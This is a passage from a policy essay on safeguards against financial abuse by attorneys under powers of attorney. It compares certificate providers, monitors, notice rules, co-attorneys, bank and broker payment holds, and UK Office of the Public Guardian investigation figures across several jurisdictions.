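In Scotland, only a practising solicitor, an advocate or a doctor can certify, not a friend. The certifier must interview the principal immediately before she signs, and must have no reason to believe that she is under undue influence. The certifier must also be satisfied that she understands the power, either from personal knowledge of her or after consulting someone else who knows her, whom the certificate names. The interview requirement would have prevented the main defect in KA's case if the certifier had obeyed it, because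 an earlier telephone call would not count. Friends can still help by telling the certifier what they know about her, but the certifier makes the judgment.

In New South Wales, a lawyer or other authorised witness must explain an enduring power to the principal, watch her sign and certify that she appeared to understand it. The witness does not have to certify anything about pressure.

Florida requires two witnesses and a notary. This makes a signature harder to forge, but neither the witnesses nor the notary has to question the principal about what the attorney could do. A confused woman who can produce her driving licence and sign her name might meet the requirements. Nobody appears to have compared how often attorneys steal under these different rules.

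### Should only professionals certify?

The first argument for restricting the role in England to professionals is that a competent solicitor or social worker, unlike KA's friend, would have known what to ask, seen KA alone and kept a note. Professionals also depend less on the family's goodwill. A friend of fifty years would find it awkward to tell a woman that they doubt she understands what she is signing, especially if their children were once married to each other.

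A friend also has the advantage of knowing the donor. Helen may know that Doris has never trusted Alan with money, or notice that she is less sharp today than usual. A solicitor meeting Doris for the first time doesn't know what she is usually like, and a polite person with early dementia can seem quite well for half an hour.

Professional status also does not guarantee care or honesty. Cornford was the professional provider in his cases. *Estate planner banned from profession after falsely witnessing LPA* (Today's Wills and Probate) reports that Ian Heslop, a self-employed consultant working for Co-operative Legal Services, signed as witness to the signatures of a donor and two attorneys in November 2024 although he had not seen them sign, which made the LPA invalid. Solicitors can fail at the interview itself. Hilborne (2026), in *Elderly client "did not understand" change solicitor made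 to will*, reports that a judge criticised a solicitor for not making sure that an elderly man with Parkinson's disease understood a change to his instructions. That case was about a will, but a certificate provider also needs to be able to check a person's understanding.

If every donor made both kinds of LPA, the present 1.6 million applications a year would mean about 800,000 interviews. At £100 each, these would cost donors £80 million a year. The extra cost would be lower because some donors already pay a professional, but it would fall on the people who now do the forms at home. Some might put off making an LPA until it was too late.

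A narrower reform would still let friends act as providers but limit the professional route to regulated occupations, whose members can be struck off by their regulator. That would have excluded Cornford but not Helen. It would not have helped KA, whose friend needed instructions and a reason to follow them. *Mental Capacity Law and Policy* suggests using the new forms to make providers aware of their duties and help them record evidence at the time. If the form had required KA's friend to write down what KA said her daughter could do, the friend would have had to ask KA, ring her back or invent an answer. The OPG could then read a sample of the answers and telephone some of the donors. That seems a better first step than a ban on friends, because it would also improve professionals' interviews.

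## Monitors, notified people and co-attorneys

A certificate provider's job ends once the donor has signed. A principal who wants someone to watch her attorney after that can name a monitor, who may inspect his records but can't handle the money. She can also choose people who must be told about the power, or appoint a second attorney to share the authority. These arrangements usually cost little, but they all depend on another private person doing the job well.

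### New York's monitor

New York rewrote its law on powers of attorney in 2009, after a long study by the state's Law Revision Commission. The new official form let principals name a monitor. The law firm Cole Schotz notes that the reform was not retroactive, so a principal with an older document had to sign a new one to name a monitor.

The New York State Senate's *Appointment of monitor* (2014) gives the official text of the monitor's rights, which were still in force in January 2026. For example, Grace, who lives in Albany, might appoint her son Daniel as attorney and her friend Ruth as monitor.

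1. Ruth can require Daniel to give her a record of everything he has received, spent and done on Grace's behalf. She can also ask for a copy of the power.
2. She can ask Grace's bank, or anyone else who holds records of those transactions, for copies.
3. If Daniel doesn't produce his records, she can bring a "special proceeding", a streamlined court case, to make him do so. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Obligations Law Section 5-1510* shows that such a case can also test whether the power is valid and whether Grace had capacity when she signed it.
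4. If the court removes Daniel or revokes the power, it can order him to hand over Grace's property and his records to a successor, a government body or her legal representative.

Ruth can ask without grounds for suspicion, and she doesn't have to start in court, as a worried relative usually must under the American model act. The right to bank records is especially useful because Ruth can compare them with Daniel's list and find any withdrawals he left out. But the statute lets her "compel" only Daniel. She may "request and receive" records from the bank, and a cautious bank may need persuading.

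Ruth also sees a payment only after Daniel has made it, and she cannot block the next one. According to FindLaw's *Appointment of monitor*, the law does not impose a fiduciary duty on her, so she could serve for ten years without asking for a statement. The rule makes some sense, since few friends would volunteer if they could be sued for missing a theft. There is no count of the New Yorkers who have named a monitor, or of the monitors who have asked for records.

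### Stricter versions in British Columbia and Japan

British Columbia uses monitors for representation agreements, which let an adult appoint someone to help with health care, personal care and routine finances. An adult can make the simpler kind of agreement even if she cannot understand an ordinary contract, so she may be unable to supervise her representative even at the start. She must therefore name a monitor if a simple agreement covers routine finances. The exceptions are when the representative is her spouse, the Public Guardian and Trustee (a public official), a trust company or a credit union, or when two representatives must act unanimously.

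A British Columbia monitor must make reasonable efforts to find out whether the representative is behaving properly. The monitor may visit the adult and demand accounts, and must report any concerns that persist to the Public Guardian and Trustee. The Act, as reproduced by BC Publications, also lets an adult make a substitute representative's authority conditional on the appointment of a monitor. The exemption for spouses is the weak point, because spouses can also steal from the adult.

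Under Japan's voluntary guardianship system, which dates from a 1999 law, the principal signs a contract before a notary while she has capacity. The guardian she has chosen gains no authority under the contract until a family court appoints a supervisor. The supervisor can inspect the guardian's work and the principal's property, and reports to the court. The guardian's spouse, parents, children and siblings cannot be the supervisor.

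This is the only one of the three systems in which the guardian cannot start without a supervisor. But somebody has to apply to the court when the principal's capacity declines, and the principal pays the supervisor's fee. As in Quebec and Switzerland, someone who also holds an ordinary power of attorney may keep using it and never apply.

### Compulsory notice under enduring powers

England relied on notice to relatives long before New York introduced monitors. An attorney registering an enduring power of attorney (EPA) must notify the donor and at least three of her relatives, in an order set by law. Her spouse or civil partner comes first, followed by her children, parents, siblings and then more distant relatives.

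An attorney who has to notify one person in a category of relatives must notify everyone in it. MyLawyer, a commercial legal site, gives the example of a donor with a spouse, one child, ten siblings and no living parents, whose attorney must notify twelve people. If the donor's only relative is a child who is also the attorney, nobody receives a notice, and the Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) makes enquiries before it registers the power.

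The list prevents the attorney from leaving out a sister who distrusts him, and the notices go out when the donor is losing capacity, which is when she most needs somebody else to pay attention. But the donor cannot choose who is notified either, so a brother she has not spoken to for thirty years learns that her mind is failing while the neighbour who sees her every day is not told. And an attorney like Colin, who never registers the power, sends no notices.

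### Optional notice under lasting powers

The donor of a lasting power of attorney (LPA) chooses whom to notify and can name a friend instead of a relative. The notices go out when someone applies to register the document, and nobody receives a second one if the donor later loses capacity.

At first, donors who did not name a person to notify needed a second certificate provider. The Ministry of Justice's *Transforming the Services of the Office of the Public Guardian* (2013) reported a view that some donors were naming people they barely knew to avoid finding another provider. That rule ended in 2015, and the Office of the Public Guardian now lists people to notify among those a donor "might want to include".

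Most donors now name nobody to be notified, according to *Modernising Lasting Powers of Attorney*, the Ministry of Justice's 2022 consultation response, which gives no percentage. Some respondents wanted notification to be compulsory again, but the ministry refused because the old rule had stopped some people from making an LPA. These people had no one to notify, knew too few people to find a second certificate provider, and could not afford to pay a professional.

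That is a good reason not to make isolated people name someone, but it doesn't apply to donors with family or friends they could name. The form could ask every donor either to name someone or to tick a box to decline. Nobody would lose access to an LPA, and a son filling in the form for his mother could not leave the section blank unless she confirmed it.

Heald and O'Connell, writing for solicitors, explain that the Powers of Attorney Act 2023 will let anyone object to a registration, not only the people named in the LPA. The law firm Clarke Willmott says that under the same reforms the OPG itself will notify the attorneys and the named people. That would prevent an attorney who applies for registration from quietly failing to post the notices, but it would not help a daughter who doesn't know that the LPA exists.

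Ordinary powers of attorney involve no notice. In Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Justice*, a minister says there are no plans to change this.

### How often anyone objects

In 2011 the OPG received 174,214 applications and the Court of Protection received 107 objections to registration, according to figures Denzil Lush gave in Solicitors Journal's *LPA waiting period should be abolished, says Denzil Lush*. He thought it "perverse" to delay every application for six weeks when someone objected to only about one in 1,600. The government cut the waiting period to four weeks.

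The Ministry of Justice's *Modernising Lasting Power of Attorney* (2021), an assessment of possible reforms, reports that people sent 47 objections to the court in 2019. In 2019/20, the OPG received just under 920,000 LPAs and another 277 objections of the kind meant for the court. Together that is about one objection for every 2,800 LPAs, though the periods don't quite match and some people may have sent objections to both.

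Neither set of figures shows how many objections succeeded or how many came from people who had received a notice. The OPG also hears from relatives and local councils that nobody had notified. Court objections fell by more than half between 2011 and 2019 while applications rose fivefold. The end of the incentive to name people may have contributed to the fall, as may confusion about where to send an objection.

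Lush's figures show that objections are rare, but the waiting period may still be useful. If most donors notify nobody, few people will be able to object. Knowing that a sister will get a letter may also deter some dishonest relatives, who would never appear in the count of objections. The wait also gives the donor time to change her mind.

The bigger problem is that the people who receive a notice often have nothing to object to yet. The ministry said in its 2021 assessment that these people do not always understand the relationship between donor and attorney well enough to comment. In its 2022 response, it accepted that evidence of abuse often emerges only after registration, so "some LPAs will slip through the net". A notice about the LPA would have given a friend little reason to object unless that friend already distrusted Miss Buckley's niece.

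### Two attorneys

Co-attorneys have more power than monitors or notified people because they can act for the donor as well as watch each other. Attorneys appointed "jointly" must all agree before any of them acts. Attorneys appointed "jointly and severally" can act together or separately. If an English donor appoints two people without specifying which, they must act jointly. Under the American model act, they can act separately unless the donor says otherwise.

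Suppose each of two attorneys has a 5% chance of being dishonest, independently of the other. If they must act jointly, theft requires both to be dishonest, so the risk falls from 5% with a single attorney to 0.25% (5% × 5%). If either can act alone, one dishonest attorney is enough, and the risk nearly doubles to 9.75% (100% − 95% × 95%).

| Assumption | One attorney | Two, acting jointly | Two, jointly and severally |
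|---|---|---|---|
| Their honesty is independent | 5% | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| If one is dishonest, there is a 40% chance that the other is too | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Their honesty is independent, but one in five honest attorneys signs whatever the other sends | 5% | 2.15% | 9.75% |

These percentages are invented, but the lower rows are more realistic than the top one. Attorneys are often siblings, who expect to share the same inheritance and may resent the same care-home fees. One can persuade the other that their mother would have wanted them to have the money now. In one of the court cases that Dalley and colleagues examined, a brother and sister both felt entitled to their mother's money.

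An honest but passive co-attorney is just as much of a problem. A busy sister who signs every form her brother emails her will not stop him from misusing the power, and she may reassure the bank. But even under the less favourable assumptions, a joint appointment cuts the risk by more than half.

The table also makes joint and several appointments look worse than they are. It assumes that every dishonest attorney succeeds in stealing, but an honest co-attorney can read the same bank statements and report the theft. Under the model act, an attorney who actually knows that another is breaching his duties must tell the principal or, if she lacks capacity, take reasonable steps to protect her. These protections depend on the honest attorney checking what the other is doing.

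Joint appointments can cause practical problems. If Rita's two daughters must act jointly and one can't be reached, the other can't pay the roofer. If they disagree about selling the house, they may have to ask the court to decide. One daughter's death could also end the other's authority. Families who want bills paid on time therefore have good reason to prefer a joint and several appointment, even though it gives less protection against theft.

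A donor who appoints two attorneys can let either pay routine bills but require both to agree to large transactions. *Five Safeguards to Consider Adding to Any Power of Attorney for Finances*, an American leaflet from 2017, suggests requiring a second signature for the sale of a house or a large investment, and warns that co-attorneys must be able to work together. English donors can do this by appointing attorneys jointly for some decisions and jointly and severally for others.

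Donors can easily get the wording wrong. A donor who ticks "jointly and severally" and then writes that both attorneys must approve any payment above £5,000 has contradicted herself. If the court strikes out the £5,000 condition, either attorney can empty the account alone. Lush said that clauses incompatible with the type of appointment were the most common mistakes among the invalid provisions that the OPG had to ask the court to strike out. Applications to strike out invalid provisions rose from 412 in 2011 to 1,200 in 2012.

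### Choosing someone who will look

A monitor or co-attorney is of little use if the attorney chose them. Chris Munday, a solicitor quoted by Solicitors Journal, argued that requiring a second certificate provider added nothing, because an abuser who had set up "a man of straw" as the first would find another for the second. Similarly, a son who helps his mother with the form could suggest his wife as monitor. Japan addresses this directly by barring the guardian's close relatives from the monitor's role, but New York's monitor section has no such rule.

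An independent person may still not know enough to be useful. Ruth may not know that she is the monitor if Grace never gave her a copy of the document. She may be older than Grace, or have no idea what a year of care should cost. The American leaflet recommends requiring the attorney to give a trusted person an inventory when he takes over and annual accounts after that. This seems better than only giving Ruth the right to ask, since she would notice if nothing arrived in January and could see the figures without accusing Daniel of anything. Grace should also name a substitute in case Ruth dies first.

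Relatives usually know more than outsiders, but family quarrels can affect how they monitor an attorney. The Ministry of Justice found that objections to LPAs often arise from family disputes and from donors not having explained their choice, and pointed out that nobody can tell a malicious objection from a justified one without investigating it. A brother who resents not being chosen might use a monitor's powers to question every taxi fare, which might lead Daniel to resign. But siblings who get on badly may also check each other's work far more carefully than siblings who are close.

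Appointing a monitor can also reduce the principal's privacy. New York's section doesn't postpone the monitor's rights until the principal loses capacity, so Ruth could read about Grace's pharmacy bills, or the loan to her other son, while Grace is still well. Grace could ask the lawyer drafting the power to delay those rights, but then somebody would have to decide when she had lost capacity, as with a springing power.

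Neither Keilitz and colleagues nor the ministry's two papers report any study of whether people with a monitor, a notified person or a co-attorney lose less money. A simple comparison of people with and without these safeguards would be hard to interpret, because people who name a monitor may be more careful or may already distrust their attorney, and a monitor will uncover thefts that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

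Most people with a suitable friend or relative should still name one, because it takes little effort and an honest attorney has little to fear from it. People with nobody to name get no help from these safeguards, and they may also be the least likely to have a visitor who notices that something is wrong. Some can pay an accountant to receive the yearly accounts. A bank may invite a customer to name a trusted contact whom it can call about suspected exploitation, but that also requires someone trustworthy. The ministry has considered letting councils and the police register a concern about someone before she makes an LPA, which would at least cover isolated people whom those bodies already know to be at risk.

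## Banks and brokers as gatekeepers, from 2016

A monitor usually learns of a payment after the money has gone, but a bank or broker handles the payment and has a chance to stop it. It can compare the payment with years of the customer's spending, and it often knows whether the customer or her attorney gave the instruction. People with no friend or relative to name as a monitor usually still have a bank.

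Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse* mentions an Alabama man who defrauded an elderly relative of $500,000 by using a power of attorney to transfer the money. Someone at a financial firm could in principle have questioned the transfers, but firms often don't, for several reasons.

### Why firms hesitate

Theft by an attorney can look like spending on care. Suppose Frances has dementia, and her account starts paying $3,000 a month to her son Martin, who is her attorney. He may be stealing from her, or he may have given up his job to look after her and be drawing a wage that the power of attorney allows. The bank can see the amount and the payee, but not whether Martin is caring for her.

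Phelan, O'Donnell and McCarthy (2023), in *Financial abuse of older people by third parties in banking institutions*, studied five Irish banks and found that staff often missed financial abuse and that cases were complex to handle. They called for better training, closer cooperation with other organisations and a change in attitudes to financial entitlement. A cashier who assumes that a son is entitled to his mother's savings is unlikely to question him.

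Strict American privacy rules also made it hard for advisers to discuss a suspicious payment with a client's family or friends, according to Carlin, Umar and Yi in *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse*. Firms already had to report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the US Treasury, but a report did not stop the payment, and investigators often could not recover the money.

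Firms also worry about liability. A bank may face a claim from the customer if it pays a thief, but turning away an honest attorney may cause her to miss a care-home payment. American law on powers of attorney adds a specific penalty for wrongly refusing an attorney.

### The penalty for refusing a valid power

Section 120 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act deals with banks that reject sound documents. NCCUSL offered states two versions, one for any power that the principal acknowledged before a notary and one only for powers on the state's official form. The procedure is much the same in both:

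1. When Martin presents the power, the bank has seven business days to accept it or ask for more. It can ask him to certify facts under penalty of perjury, or request a translation or a lawyer's opinion.
2. After receiving what it asked for, the bank has five business days to accept the power.
3. The bank can't insist on its own form if the power already gives Martin the authority he needs.
4. If the bank refuses without a permitted reason, a court can order it to accept the power and pay the legal costs of the case.

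A bank may refuse a power of attorney for fairly broad reasons. It may do so if it knows that the power has ended, or believes in good faith that the power is invalid or doesn't cover the transaction. It may also refuse if it has reported to adult protective services a good-faith belief that Martin may be exploiting Frances, or knows that someone else has made such a report.

New York has its own law, under which a court has since 2021 been able to award damages for an unreasonable refusal.

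Section 120 still leaves a bank with a reason to pay when it is merely uneasy, because the act's good-faith reliance rule generally protects it if it pays, while a refusal may end in court. A compliance officer who understands the exceptions can report her suspicion and refuse, but a busy cashier may know only that head office dislikes complaints about rejected powers of attorney.

### Trusted contacts and temporary holds

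In January 2016 the North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA), an association of state securities regulators, approved a model law on the financial exploitation of vulnerable adults, usually called the Model Act. If brokers and investment advisers suspect exploitation, the act lets them delay a payment without rejecting the attorney altogether. It also lets them talk to a trusted contact whom the client has named.

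The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, introduced similar rules nationwide in February 2018. Rule 4512 requires brokers to make reasonable efforts to get the name of a trusted contact, and Rule 2165 lets them hold a suspicious payment. Rininger (2023), a law review article, describes the two rules as a right to delay payments and a duty to let customers name a contact.

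Suppose Frances's savings are with a broker and she named her sister Louise as her trusted contact before she became ill. Martin asks the broker to send $60,000 to his own account for repairs to Frances's house.

1. The broker can ring Louise and ask whether she knows about the repairs. Louise can't give instructions, and she gains no access to the account.
2. If the broker reasonably believes that Martin is exploiting Frances, it can hold the payment for up to 15 business days. It must start an internal review immediately.
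3. Within two business days it must tell Louise and everyone authorised to deal with the account, but it can leave out anyone it suspects.
4. If the review supports its suspicion, it can extend the hold by 10 business days. Since 2022 it has been able to add another 30 if it has reported the matter to a state regulator, a state agency or a court.

The broker can therefore hold a suspicious payment for up to 55 business days (eleven weeks) on its own, though an agency or court can shorten or lengthen the hold. The hold applies only to that payment, not to the whole account, so the broker can go on paying Frances's care home.

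The trusted contact is often the more useful of the two tools. The head of Alabama's securities division told Carlin and colleagues that firms resolved nine out of ten cases by reaching the contact, and used a hold as the last resort. But the arrangement fails if Frances named Martin as her contact, because a firm that suspects him doesn't have to ring him but then has nobody else to ask.

| Rule | Firms covered | What it lets or makes them do | Time limit |
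|---|---|---|---|
| NASAA Model Act, 2016 | Mostly brokers and investment advisers in states that adopted it | May call a trusted contact or delay a payment | 15 business days, plus 10 |
| FINRA Rule 4512, as amended in 2018 | Brokers nationwide | Must try to obtain a trusted contact | None |
| FINRA Rule 2165, 2018 | Brokers nationwide | May hold a payment | 15 business days, plus 10, plus 30 |
| Senior Safe Act, 2018 | Banks, brokers, advisers and other financial firms | May report suspected exploitation with protection from liability | None |

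The Senior Safe Act, a federal law of May 2018, protects firms and their trained staff if they report suspicions to the authorities in good faith and with reasonable care. It doesn't authorise anyone to hold a payment.

The rules on holds leave out much of what attorneys do. Of the thirty states that had adopted provisions like the Model Act by the end of 2020, only Delaware, Kentucky, Texas, Virginia and Washington extended them to all financial institutions. Some other states have separate laws for banks. Without such a law, the broker can hold Martin's $60,000 request, but the teller at Frances's bank has no equivalent rule to rely on when Martin empties her checking account.

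In December 2024 several US agencies jointly encouraged banks to train staff, use trusted contacts and report exploitation, but their statement did not "impose new regulatory requirements", according to PYMNTS's *Government Agencies Suggest Practices to Combat Elder Financial Exploitation*. The Daily Upside's *Can Advisors Do More to Combat Elder Financial Abuse?* reports that in 2026 advocates were still urging lawmakers to give advisers and bankers more power to protect clients.

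### Did permission to intervene reduce exploitation?

The Model Act gives firms no reward for calling a trusted contact and no penalty for doing nothing, so it was unclear whether the Act would change anything. Carlin and colleagues published the main test of its effect in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2023. They studied the exploitation of older people by strangers, carers and relatives, and did not separate out cases involving powers of attorney.

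Their method depends on states having adopted their laws at different times. Delaware, Missouri and Washington had similar laws before 2016, and another 27 states followed between 2016 and 2020. The researchers counted the reports of suspected elder exploitation that financial firms sent to the Treasury from each of 3,139 counties each month from 2014 to 2020. They compared the change in a state after its law took effect with the change over the same months in states without one. This difference-in-differences design removes the national rise in reports, which affected both groups.

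About three-quarters of the weight in the main estimate comes from comparing states that adopted the law with states that never did. This comparison would be misleading if exploitation had already been falling in the adopting states, but the researchers found similar trends in both groups before adoption. They also found no link between a state's decision to adopt and its earlier number of cases, its income or the size of its elderly population. The results held when they matched similar counties in different states and when they left out any one state. No test can prove that the two groups would have continued to follow similar trends without the law.

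The table gives the declines from the August 2022 draft, which sets out the yearly estimates for both sets of data.

| Fall after the law took effect | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Firms' reports to the Treasury, as a share of a standard deviation | 3% | 7% |
| The same, as a share of the average | 9% | 23% |
| Crimes in FBI data, as a share of a standard deviation | 3.3% | 6.1% |
| The same, as a share of the average | 3.9% | 7.2% |

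The standard deviation, which measures how much the counts vary between counties and months, is 4.1 reports, against an average of 1.3. It is this large because about 80% of the monthly county counts are zero and a few are very high. The second-year fall of 7% of a standard deviation is about 0.3 reports per county per month, or between three and four a year. Rice Business, part of the university where two of the researchers work, puts the overall fall in the published study at 15% of the average. A May 2020 draft put it at 4 to 6%, so the estimate has changed a good deal between versions.

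Reports can fall even if theft does not, because a broker who rings Louise and hears that the roof really is leaking may decide not to file a report that he would have filed before. So the researchers looked at crimes recorded by local police in an FBI database that had cost the victim money. They compared victims aged 65 and over with those aged 50 to 64 in the same state and month, which removes the effect of any change in policing that affected both age groups. Crimes against the older group also fell, but by less than reports did.

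The police figures make it much more likely that exploitation itself fell. They are weaker evidence about abuse by attorneys, because a woman with dementia whose son controls her account is unlikely to go to the police. The agencies contributing to the database also covered only about a third of the US population in 2013.

Fiduciaries such as attorneys appeared in only 7% of the 2019 sample of bank reports, so the law could have reduced other kinds of exploitation without affecting exploitation by attorneys. One comparison suggests it did affect people close to the victim. Reports fell at banks and similar institutions, which mostly report theft by relatives and carers, but not at money-transfer businesses, which mostly report overseas scams. Attorneys may well be among the relatives who were deterred, but the data are not enough to confirm this.

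Rice Business reports that credit-card cases also fell significantly, which is harder to explain if the cause was brokers and advisers stopping theft. In the 2022 draft, the researchers used these cases as a comparison group that the law was less likely to affect, since advisers seldom handle card payments. Relatives may have become more cautious about every account once they knew that an adviser was watching, or something else may have changed in those states.

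The decline was larger in counties with more investment advisers per head. Brokers seemed to matter less, perhaps because advisers usually know their clients better. The decline was also larger where older people were more isolated, as measured by Facebook friendships and the number of religious congregations, so the rules may help some people who have nobody to name as a monitor. The researchers found no rise in regulatory action or customer complaints against advisers. That is reassuring about deliberate misuse of the new powers, but it is weaker evidence about the harm to honest attorneys who waited three weeks for a payment and never complained to a regulator.

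### Training the cashier

AARP's BankSafe course teaches tellers and managers to recognise exploitation and decide how to respond. Researchers at Virginia Tech evaluated it over six months with nearly 2,000 staff, comparing those who had taken the course with those who had not. The trained staff reported about four times as many suspicious incidents and saved about 16 times as much money.

These very large differences are encouraging because the training is cheap. But AARP both created the course and funded the evaluation, and the amount of money saved can depend on a handful of big cases. If one trained teller stops a $200,000 transfer, the whole group looks far more effective. More reports could also include more false alarms, so a fuller test would follow the flagged customers to find out how many were really at risk. Like the Model Act study, the evaluation covers exploitation in general,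 and training that works against lottery scams may help less when the person at the counter has legal authority to withdraw the money.

### What British banks should check

British banks have no direct equivalent of section 120 or the Model Act. In December 2025, the Office of the Public Guardian and the UK Regulators Network reissued their joint guide for banks and utilities, which is intended to make things easier for honest attorneys while alerting staff to warning signs.

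The guide says the law does not require banks to see the original paper LPA. An attorney can give the bank a code that opens an online summary of any LPA registered since the start of 2016. The bank should not accept a screenshot of that summary, because the LPA may have changed since. For older documents, it can accept a certified copy or ask the OPG to search the register, which is free and takes up to five working days. Staff should not assess a customer's mental capacity themselves. When an attorney asks to take over an account, the bank should tell the customer.

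In one of the guide's examples, Gary asks a bank to remortgage his cousin Stephen's house to pay for an accessible bathroom. A bank employee makes a routine check of the online summary and sees that Gary must act jointly with another relative, so she contacts that relative. She also contacts Stephen, because he may still have capacity and a remortgage is a big decision. After speaking to everyone, she feels able to deal with the application. If Stephen had advanced dementia, the main safeguard would be the requirement that the other relative agree.

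The warning signs include unusual spending, repeatedly unpaid bills, a signature that doesn't match the bank's records, and decisions that benefit the attorney instead of the donor. Staff should report these to the OPG, which replies within five days to say whether it has enough evidence to investigate, and aims to finish a full investigation within 70 days. The guide gives no procedure for holding a payment in the meantime, although an attorney could empty most accounts in 70 days.

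Banks have some room to act under other rules. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the Supreme Court said that a bank with reasonable grounds to believe that an agent is trying to defraud its customer must not carry out the agent's instruction until it has checked. This is stricter than the American reliance rule, which depends on actual knowledge. Since October 2024, British payment rules have also let banks delay some outgoing payments by up to four business days when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A bank can make a few telephone calls in that time, but the delay is too short for an OPG investigation.

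When a bank gets the decision wrong, the customer can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms out of court. It decides what is fair and reasonable and can order compensation, whether the bank obstructed a valid LPA or ignored signs of theft. An attorney can complain on the donor's behalf. This works well when the bank has refused the attorney access to the account, but if the attorney is the thief, there may be no complaint until a deputy or executor takes over.

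### Attorneys who can't get in

British evidence on honest attorneys is mostly about banks obstructing them. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks, reviewed how they handle powers of attorney and found that some customers and their representatives could not get money to pay essential bills, according to MoneyAge's *FCA calls on banks and societies to improve power of attorney policies*. Some firms had clear procedures, while others were unsure what to do. Parallel Parliament's *Bank Services* (2025) records a Treasury minister answering a question about such delays by citing banks' duty under the Equality Act 2010 to make reasonable adjustments for disabled customers.

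Which?'s *Banking with dementia* warns that banks often restrict a joint account after one holder loses capacity, unless there is a registered power of attorney or a deputy. The restriction protects the person who can no longer check the statements, but it can leave the other holder without access to the household's money.

Many families avoid the formal route. LINK, which runs Britain's cash machine network, reports that 54% of people who help someone with banking do so without formal authority, and that some share passwords or security codes. The 54% figure comes from a YouGov survey of 849 helpers in the winter of 2025–26, which was not nationally representative. Lees looked at members of a research panel run by the charity Money and Mental Health who had let somebody else use their account. Lees found that 65% of them had used an unauthorised method, such as handing over a card, and only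 14% had used a power of attorney. The panel's members have experience of mental health problems, so they may differ a lot from older donors with dementia.

These workarounds weaken the bank as a gatekeeper. If a daughter withdraws £200 with her mother's card and PIN, the bank assumes the mother made the withdrawal. If the daughter had registered an LPA with the bank, it would know who was spending the money and could notice if the spending changed after she took over. Obstructing honest attorneys can therefore make theft harder to detect, because it encourages people to pose as the customer.

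Some banks offer more limited access than a power of attorney gives. In *All together now* (Lees, 2025), the charity argues that a power of attorney can feel too blunt, handing over too much for too long. It wants every bank to offer carers' cards, account notifications and payment controls. A carer's card lets a helper spend up to a set amount without seeing the rest of the money. Of the 18 British providers the charity checked for *If I Needed Someone* (Lees, 2025), a report sponsored by Nationwide, seven offered carers' cards and three offered alerts to a trusted person. Such alerts would also be useful under an LPA. For example, a donor could have her sister notified whenever her attorney moved more than £1,000.

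On 5 November 2026 UK Finance, the British banks' trade association, announced new initiatives to improve access to banking for people who face barriers to managing their money, including those with limited or fluctuating capacity. It had already promised, in an earlier set of principles, more consistent document requirements and less need for customers to notify different parts of the same bank. Bolwig (2026), in *Mental capacity and financial independence*, writes that the new initiatives raise questions for financial advisers about supporting clients' independence while protecting them from exploitation. It is too early to know whether banks will turn away fewer attorneys because of them.

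### Blocked thefts and delayed bills

Even a good check will stop more honest payments than thefts if theft is rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose attorneys ask a bank to make 10,000 large payments, of which 1% are thefts. A check that flags 80% of the thefts and 5% of the honest payments would catch 80 thefts and delay 495 honest payments, or about six for every theft caught. If only 0.1% of the payments were thefts, the same check would delay more than sixty honest payments for every theft caught.

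Delaying six honest payments to block one theft could still be worthwhile. If the average theft was £20,000, blocking the 80 thefts would save £1.6 million, or about £3,200 for every honest payment delayed. A two-day wait while the bank makes a call costs a family far less than that. A frozen account might cost more if the care home gives the resident notice or a house sale falls through.

The case for questioning a particular payment is therefore much stronger than the case for shutting out the attorney. A bank that suspects Martin could hold a transfer to his own account while still paying the care home, the electricity company and the insurer directly. It could also accept an invoice for the roof and pay the roofer. If Martin is honest, he would face a few days' delay and some embarrassment. To steal money through a roofing invoice, he would have to set up a fake roofer with a bank account.

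Section 120 and similar laws would be easier to defend if they distinguished more clearly between rejecting a power of attorney and delaying a single payment. A bank deserves a penalty for rejecting a valid power because the form is unfamiliar. But if it accepts the power, holds one odd payment for a week, tells the family why and keeps paying the bills, it should have the same protection whether the money is in a brokerage account or a checking account.

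## Why abuse is rarely detected, prosecuted or repaid

Cases of financial abuse by attorneys drop out at every step on the way to repayment. Suppose Harold has dementia and lives in a care home, and his son and attorney, Stuart, has taken £60,000 from his savings over two years. Before Harold can get the money back, somebody has to notice that it is missing and report it, an official body has to take up the case, and somebody has to win a claim against Stuart while he can still pay.

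Most cases probably never lead to prosecution or repayment because nobody reports them. The 2011 report on the New York State survey estimated that for every case of financial exploitation known to agencies, about 44 others went unreported. That ratio depends on the survey's exploitation rate of 4.2%. Peterson and colleagues later put the rate at 2.7%, which would reduce the 44 to about 28. Both estimates of unreported cases are old, cover every kind of financial exploitation and leave out people like Harold.

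### From a concern to an investigation

Suppose Harold's niece Carol sees one of his bank statements and reports Stuart to the Office of the Public Guardian (OPG). It may not investigate. In the year to March 2026, the OPG received 13,183 concerns, accepted 3,645 (28%) for investigation and referred the remaining 9,538 to other services. A year earlier it had accepted 3,823 from a smaller total. The OPG attributes the fall to stricter triage and a greater focus on large, complex investigations.

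Many of the Office of the Public Guardian's refusals to investigate follow from the law. *Investigations at OPG* (2026) explains that the office cannot investigate if the donor has died, has mental capacity or has revoked the power, or if the attorney has stepped down. It also cannot investigate a relative or carer who holds no official role.

According to its form for reporting concerns, the Office of the Public Guardian (OPG) can usually investigate if the donor lacks capacity now and also lacked it when the events happened. If Stuart took £20,000 while Harold could still manage his own money, that payment would usually fall outside the OPG's powers because Harold could have objected at the time, even though he can no longer do so when Carol finds out.

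Getting evidence is another obstacle. 39 Essex Chambers reported in May 2026 that lawyers raising a concern would now usually have to supply bank statements and evidence about capacity at the outset. The barristers sympathised with an office they called "wildly under-resourced", but warned of serious practical problems, because concerns often arise when someone is withholding information about the person or access to them. A solicitor acting for Carol might need statements that only Stuart can obtain.

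When care-home fees go unpaid, the OPG now notifies the attorneys and asks them to act, instead of starting with a full investigation. This suits relatives who are just disorganised. But arrears were the strongest warning sign of abuse in the court cases that Dalley and colleagues studied, and a dishonest attorney could avoid a full investigation by paying them off with the donor's remaining money.

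### What the OPG's figures count

The table compares each stage with the 10,620,245 powers on the register at the end of March 2026. Some of the investigations that the OPG closed during the year began in earlier years.

| Year to March 2026 | Number | Per 10,000 registered powers |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns that people raised | 13,183 | 12.4 |
| Concerns accepted for investigation | 3,645 | 3.4 |
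| Investigations closed | 2,982 | 2.8 |
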